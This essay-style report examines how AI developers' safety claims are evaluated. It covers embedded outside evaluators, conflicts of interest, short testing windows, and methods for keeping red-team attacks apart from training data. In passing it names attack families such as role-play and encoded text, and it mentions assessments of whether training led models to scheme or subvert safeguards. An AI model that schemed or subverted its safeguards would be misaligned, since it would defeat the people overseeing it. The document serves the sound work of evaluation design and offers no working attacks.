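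Apollo negotiated fairly strong rights to explain what it could not do. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. The rights go further than the terms of the METR and Redwood pilot, although a reader may still see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

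OpenAI keeps several other controls over the assessment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorises, though it can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is not technically feasible. Apollo has previously tested OpenAI's training against scheming, and will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means that Apollo is assessing an existing collaborator.

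Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI notes that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. Mikita Balesni, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. He says that when he asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer.

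Six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls this a real step but says that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm works in the same line of business, so he may have reasons to favour more auditing, but it is hard to dispute that six people, even with complete access, can examine only a small part of the material.

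### Conflicts of interest without a fee

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, involves a financial conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic will fund the work directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

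NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Nobody has shown that the partnership affected a finding, and Accenture had only just begun its work. But Accenture could lose the partnership as well as the evaluation contract if it criticised Anthropic severely, and readers will reasonably wonder whether that influenced a favourable report. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

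An evaluator can depend on AI companies without being paid by them, as METR's case shows. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. These disclosures make METR look less independent than an organisation that publishes nothing about its connections, which is unfair to METR and discourages other organisations from disclosing theirs.

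Such personal ties are hard to avoid. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, says that people with the right expertise will probably have met before. A rule against all personal connections could exclude many of the people able to do the work.

#### Four days instead of twenty

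Companies' control over access also affects how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio published these details about its assessment in a disclosure under the standard, which also covers conflicts of interest.

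When testers find no problems, the result is weaker evidence if the test was short, because they are much less likely to find a problem in four days than in twenty. If readers learn from the report on the model only that an independent body tested it, they will give the result more weight than the testers would.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. The evaluators could refuse bad terms, but then the company would release the model without their test and might find a less demanding evaluator.

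### Firms that sell both training data and tests

Some firms help AI developers with both training and assessment. Scale, an American company that supplies data and testing services to these developers, describes both uses in the marketing for its evaluation product. It offers private test sets that are supposed to measure a model "without overfitting", and custom tests for a model's particular weaknesses, "enabling precise improvements via new training data". For red teaming, it advertises thousands of trained attackers, libraries of tactics and private collections of attack prompts. It also says the White House selected its red-teaming product for public assessments of leading developers' models.

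This shows that Scale both supplies training data and assesses models, but it is not evidence that any of Scale's results are biased. One firm can have good reasons to do both jobs, since the people who find a weakness understand it and can write examples to correct it. Scale is also right to complain that the field lacks good tests that developers have not overfitted to. Keeping a test set private prevents developers from training on its items, as long as the firm never sells those items or close copies as training data.

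The harder problem is that a firm's private test can resemble the training data it sells, even when the two share no prompts. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 attacks from a firm's red teamers and later has its model take the firm's private test. The same people wrote both sets of prompts, with the same library of tactics and the same instructions about what counts as harm. The model may do well partly because it has learned to handle this firm's style of attack. A competitor's model trained on data bought elsewhere could score worse without being less safe.

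Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the firm's customers with other developers on the firm's test and on an unrelated one. If the customers did better only on the firm's test, a likely explanation would be that the test resembles the data they bought. But the firm would have to disclose who had bought which data. The firm could also separate its data and testing businesses, with different writers and no shared prompts, and let an outsider check the separation.

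A firm that tests a model and also sells data to repair it has conflicting financial incentives. It gains when its tests reveal weaknesses, so it has a reason to be thorough or even to exaggerate. It also wants the developer to come back, so it has a reason to show improvement after the developer has bought the data. The second incentive matters more for assessment because it affects the score after the repair, which is the score most likely to appear in a safety report.

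### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. One of its pledges is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The wording NPR quotes doesn't bar the auditor from helping with repairs, or a developer from training on the auditor's attacks and then citing the same auditor's tests.

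OpenAI says that its November agreements support its obligations under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). One of these agreements is with Goodfire, whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers so that they can make improvements. On OpenAI's interpretation, an outside organisation can help a developer repair its models and still count towards the developer's promise of independent assessment.

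The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but doesn't require it. Kokotajlo wants laws that require third-party evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Such laws would help evaluators negotiate for more time and access. But they would keep assessment separate from repair only if they also set rules for who may see the evaluators' attacks and when.

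## Ways to keep training data and test data apart

A developer can set rules about who may see an attack and when without waiting for a law. One red-teaming programme can supply both training data and test results if the developer decides which findings to use for each before training on any of them.

*Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) calls it "Grade-your-own-Exam" to test a model repeatedly on the final test set and adjust it to do better. The remedy is to hide the test data until development ends and use it only for the final evaluation. This is harder in red teaming, because findings arrive throughout development and some are too dangerous to hold back until then.

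### Splitting the findings by family

After the first round of attacks and before any training, staff group the successful attacks into families, such as role-play, foreign languages or encoded text. They then randomly assign each whole family to training or testing. Someone outside the training team keeps the test families.

Randomly splitting individual prompts is not enough to keep training and test data apart, because red teamers reuse attacks that work. Suppose each attack appears in five different wordings, and each prompt has an equal chance of going into the training or test data. About 94% of the test prompts (1 − 0.5⁴) will have at least one other wording of the same attack in the training data. A check for exact matches, like the one in *ReSI*, would miss all of these overlaps.

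The split makes the developer's training data less varied, which matters given how much variety helped in the experiments described earlier. It also requires judgement, because some attacks, such as a role-play in Dutch, belong to two families. The cautious choice is to put these attacks in the training data.

A limited search found no developer that has published a split of its own red team's findings in which each family goes entirely into training data or entirely into test data. Google DeepMind came close by keeping some tools out of Gemini's training data. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, at least reports the number of families in its safety test. The test has 11,167 cases from 3,867 families, and the cases beyond the first in each family are variants.

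### Private tests held by an outside body

An outside body can write the test, publish its definitions of harm, keep the prompts secret and return only the scores. This protects against direct training on the test, and readers don't have to rely on the developer's records. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) did part of this by keeping about 75% of its prompts private. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts and earned double pay for those that triggered a safety problem, so the private set came from red teaming.

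The best-documented case is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps confidential. MLCommons forbids the firms that write its prompts from licensing them to several customers. Developers may not tune a system to refuse selectively on the benchmark's topics, and violations can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance partly through the developers' own declarations, so it could miss developers who carefully hide violations. It is also not entirely separate from the companies it tests, since the paper's many authors include staff of Google and Meta.

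Even if an evaluator keeps its test prompts secret, the developer could record them when they are sent to a model running on the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this that Google tried with a Gemini Flash Lite model. The model is run on the prompts inside a sealed computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the prompts came from private sets belonging to MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The environment runs on Google's cloud, so evaluators have to trust the cryptographic checks on it.

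A developer can train on similar prompts even if the test prompts are kept completely secret. AILuminate tests only single exchanges, so it can't replace attackers who adapt to a model's answers.

### A fresh team for the final assessment

The red team that found the first failures knows what the developer has repaired, and the developer knows that team's methods. A new team avoids both problems if it sees neither the earlier findings nor the training data, though it will spend some time rediscovering old attacks.

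Changing the red team makes results harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, warns that results can change significantly with the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) identifies thirteen ways instructions varied across 228 exercises and methods, including the definition of harm and the incentives. The new team should therefore attack both the old and new versions of the model under the same instructions, preferably without knowing which is which.

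The team can come from inside the company. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes an internal evaluation group that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the company's leaders. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts internal assessors for open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent. American defence practice is stricter about roles, and under *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), a developer's own assessment should not replace the separate evaluator's.

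Google has an internal version of this arrangement. Its developers run development evaluations throughout training, and a group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations at key milestones. In its original Gemini report, which HackerNoon republished, Google described the assurance datasets as "strictly held-out". But readers benefit only if Google publishes the results. In April 2025, Google told Fortune that it had completed assurance evaluations before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the report with more safety information was still "forthcoming".

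### Retesting repaired failures separately

The old attacks remain useful after the developer has trained on them. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest periodic red teaming to find out whether updates have weakened safeguards that used to work. Meta did this kind of retest when it re-ran old prompts on new versions of Llama 2.

The steps are to save each successful attack with its settings, run it several times on both the old and the repaired model, and report the result under its own heading. One run per attack is too few, because if an attack still works 20% of the time, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. This mainly takes computing time, plus people to check the judge's decisions.

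*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a "shadow mode" in which an AI agent works on real requests but can't change anything outside the test. Adding records from these sessions to the retest might reveal that a repair has made the agent worse at ordinary work.

Developers should not average the retest with the results of new attacks. At the rates in the invented example near the start (0.2% for old attacks and 3% for new ones), a developer that ran 1,000 of each would report a combined rate of 1.6%. If it ran 9,000 old attacks and 1,000 new ones, it would report 0.48% for the same model. The combined rate fails Chouldechova and colleagues' condition of conceptual coherence because it mixes two different probabilities in proportions that the developer happened to choose.

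### Retiring a test

The developer should move a test to the retest collection and replace it with a new one once the test has informed training, whether the developer trained on its prompts, designed a fix around what they revealed, or used its scores to choose a version. Someone has to log each use of a test so that the developer knows when this has happened.

Held-out sets lose value even when nobody trains on them directly. A safety report may include examples from the set, and a fix for one finding may also fix others in the same family. Scores also reveal information about the set, which the reusable holdout is designed to limit. AILuminate reports one of five grades overall and for each of 12 kinds of harm, so the overall grade has 5 possible values, while the 12 grades together have 5¹², or about 244 million, possible combinations. The detailed results help developers decide what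 to improve, as Ghosh and colleagues say, but each improvement makes the next score on the same prompts less informative.

MLCommons refreshes its benchmark periodically and requires developers to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. An earlier paper, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), also discussed delaying the release of prompts, for example by six months, and withdrawing a dataset if its integrity became doubtful.

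New tests are expensive, especially when only a few specialists can write them. Scores on an old test and its replacement also aren't directly comparable, but running both on the same version of a model would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the tests themselves.

### Registering the plan in advance

Registration protects against developers or testers deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. Kaur proposes fixing in advance the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists the system under test, the kind of attacker to imitate and the vulnerability to look for. For red teaming, I would add the number of attempts, the scoring rule and when testing stops.

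Red teamers need freedom to adapt, so the plan should fix the rules of the exercise but not the attacks. Publishing the plan early would help the developer prepare, as Ren and colleagues found when defenders saw a red team's list of risks in advance. The testers can instead give a sealed copy to an outside body and publish the plan with the results.

A limited search found proposals for registration but no published example from a pre-release red-teaming exercise. The test in *Thomson* has one element of registration, because the researchers fixed all the prompts before testing any model. They had to leave out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can't be fixed in advance. About a third of the families also came unchanged from public datasets. Any developer could have trained on those, so fixing the prompts did not ensure they were held out.

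### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and uses all these procedures except the outside body's private test. The numbers are invented.

In the discovery round, a red team makes 1,200 attempts and 60 succeed. Staff sort the 60 successful attacks into 12 families of five. They randomly assign six families to training, three to a set for choosing between versions of the model, and three to a keeper outside the training team, who seals them. Before training starts, staff run each attack in the first two groups ten times on the original model, and the keeper does the same with the sealed attacks. In each of the three groups, 60% of the runs succeed.

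The developer trains several versions on the first six families and picks the one that does best on the next three. It then retests that version on the attacks used in training, and the keeper runs the sealed attacks after the choice is final. Finally, a new team with a registered plan makes 1,000 attempts on the original model and 1,000 on the chosen version, without knowing which is which. Biology specialists make another 300 independent attempts to get the chosen version to help with a biological weapon.

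| Stage | Result | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 60 of 1,200 attempts succeed (5%) | These failures exist, and this team got through 5% of the time |
| Split | Saved attacks succeed in 60% of runs on the original model | Nothing about safety yet; this is the baseline for the retest |
| Training | 24% on the families used to choose a version | This version did best of those tried |
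| Retest, trained families | 2% | The repairs mostly work on the attacks that prompted them |
| Retest, sealed families | 36% | The repairs carry over in part to three other families |
| Fresh team | 6% on the original model, 3% on the chosen version | Training roughly halved the success rate for attackers like these |
| Biology specialists | 0 of 300 | With 95% confidence, the rate is below 1% for attempts like these |

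The sealed attacks succeed far more often than the fresh team's because all of them had already worked once. The 36% is useful only when compared with the 60% from before training. Three families are too few to show how well the repairs generalize.

The 3% is the best estimate of the remaining risk from attackers like the fresh team. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 4.3%. If testers worked in sessions of ten attempts, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same session, it would be roughly 1.5% to 4.5%.

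The developer now has 30 new failures and will want to repair them. If it retrains the model before release, the 3% figure will apply to a version that nobody outside the company will use. The developer can publish the figure with that explanation and add a retest of the 30 repairs, or it can pay for another fresh assessment.

### What to put in the report

Kaur's template for reporting null results has 22 entries to complete for each model and category of harm. Several concern the reuse of attacks.

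| Entry in the template | What the developer reports | Why it matters for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation procedure | Whether the test used fixed prompts, an adaptive campaign or something else | Developers can train on fixed prompts more easily |
| Trial unit and effective sample size | What counts as one trial, with an adjustment for similar prompts | Rewordings don't count as separate evidence |
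| Minimum detectable effect | The smallest difference the test was designed to find, fixed in advance | Nobody can choose it to suit the results |
| Elicitation rate for an unsafe model | How often the procedure exposes a model known to be unsafe | Training can make old attacks much worse at exposing one |
| Semantic consistency | Results across different ways of putting the same request | A model may have learned to refuse only one wording |
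| Out-of-distribution gap | Attack success on held-out families | This comes closest to comparing old attacks with new ones |

The template has no entry for what the developer trained on. Without that information, readers can't tell what a "held-out" family was held out from. For each figure, the developer should add:

- whether it trained on the same prompts, on rewordings, on other attacks from the same families, or on none of these
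- whether the scores helped it choose a version, and how many versions it compared
- who had seen the attacks before the test, including any firm that sold it training data
- how many earlier models had faced the same attacks
- whether the judge that scored the test also selected the training data
- what changed in the model or its filters after the test.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, covers some of this, including the purpose of each part of the data, the rules for revising items after the split, and how evaluators protect and refresh held-out items. The benchmark in *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a paper on protecting private information in prompts, is a small working example. It has 256 prompts, made from 32 templates with eight variants each, and the researchers released a list of the templates and a card showing the split between training, development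 and test data. A red team couldn't safely publish its most dangerous prompts, but it could publish the number of attacks in each family and how it used them.

### Holding back a dangerous failure

Keeping attacks out of training raises an obvious moral problem. If a red team finds a reliable way to get instructions for a nerve agent, and the developer saves that attack for a test, anyone else who discovers it can use it in the meantime. Better measurement may protect people later, but it is a poor reason to leave them exposed to a danger the developer already knows about.

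The simplest method is to fix the failure and stop using it as a test. The developer loses one test item, and a fresh team can look for others. This works well for common kinds of failure. It works less well where specialists have found only a handful of attacks, because all of them may go into training and leave only milder failures in the held-out set. A good result on that set would then be weak evidence about the most serious harms, and the developer would need new specialists to test for them.

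A developer can also block the attack outside the model, with a filter on its inputs or outputs. Users get some protection at once, and testers can still run the attack on the model with the filter switched off. But a filter built around one attack may miss a reworded version, and it offers little protection if the developer releases the weights, since anyone running the model can remove it. The developer would also have to report separate results for the model alone and for the filtered system, because the attack is no longer a fair test of a filter built to stop it.

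Delaying the release protects the public while the developer finishes measuring. The developer can run the held-out attacks and record the results, then train on those attacks and assess the new version with fresh ones. This takes more time and requires at least one more assessment. A delay doesn't protect people exposed through the company's internal use of the model, so the developer may have to restrict that as well.

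The decision to hold back an attack for testing should depend mostly on whether the model is public. Before release, holding back a dangerous attack for a few days exposes few people to harm if the developer limits internal access and fixes the failure before launch. Once the model is public, the developer should block or fix a severe failure immediately, even if the attack can then no longer be used as a test. For a milder failure, such as rude jokes, holding back the attack for a month might be reasonable if it gives a better estimate of how often the model fails.
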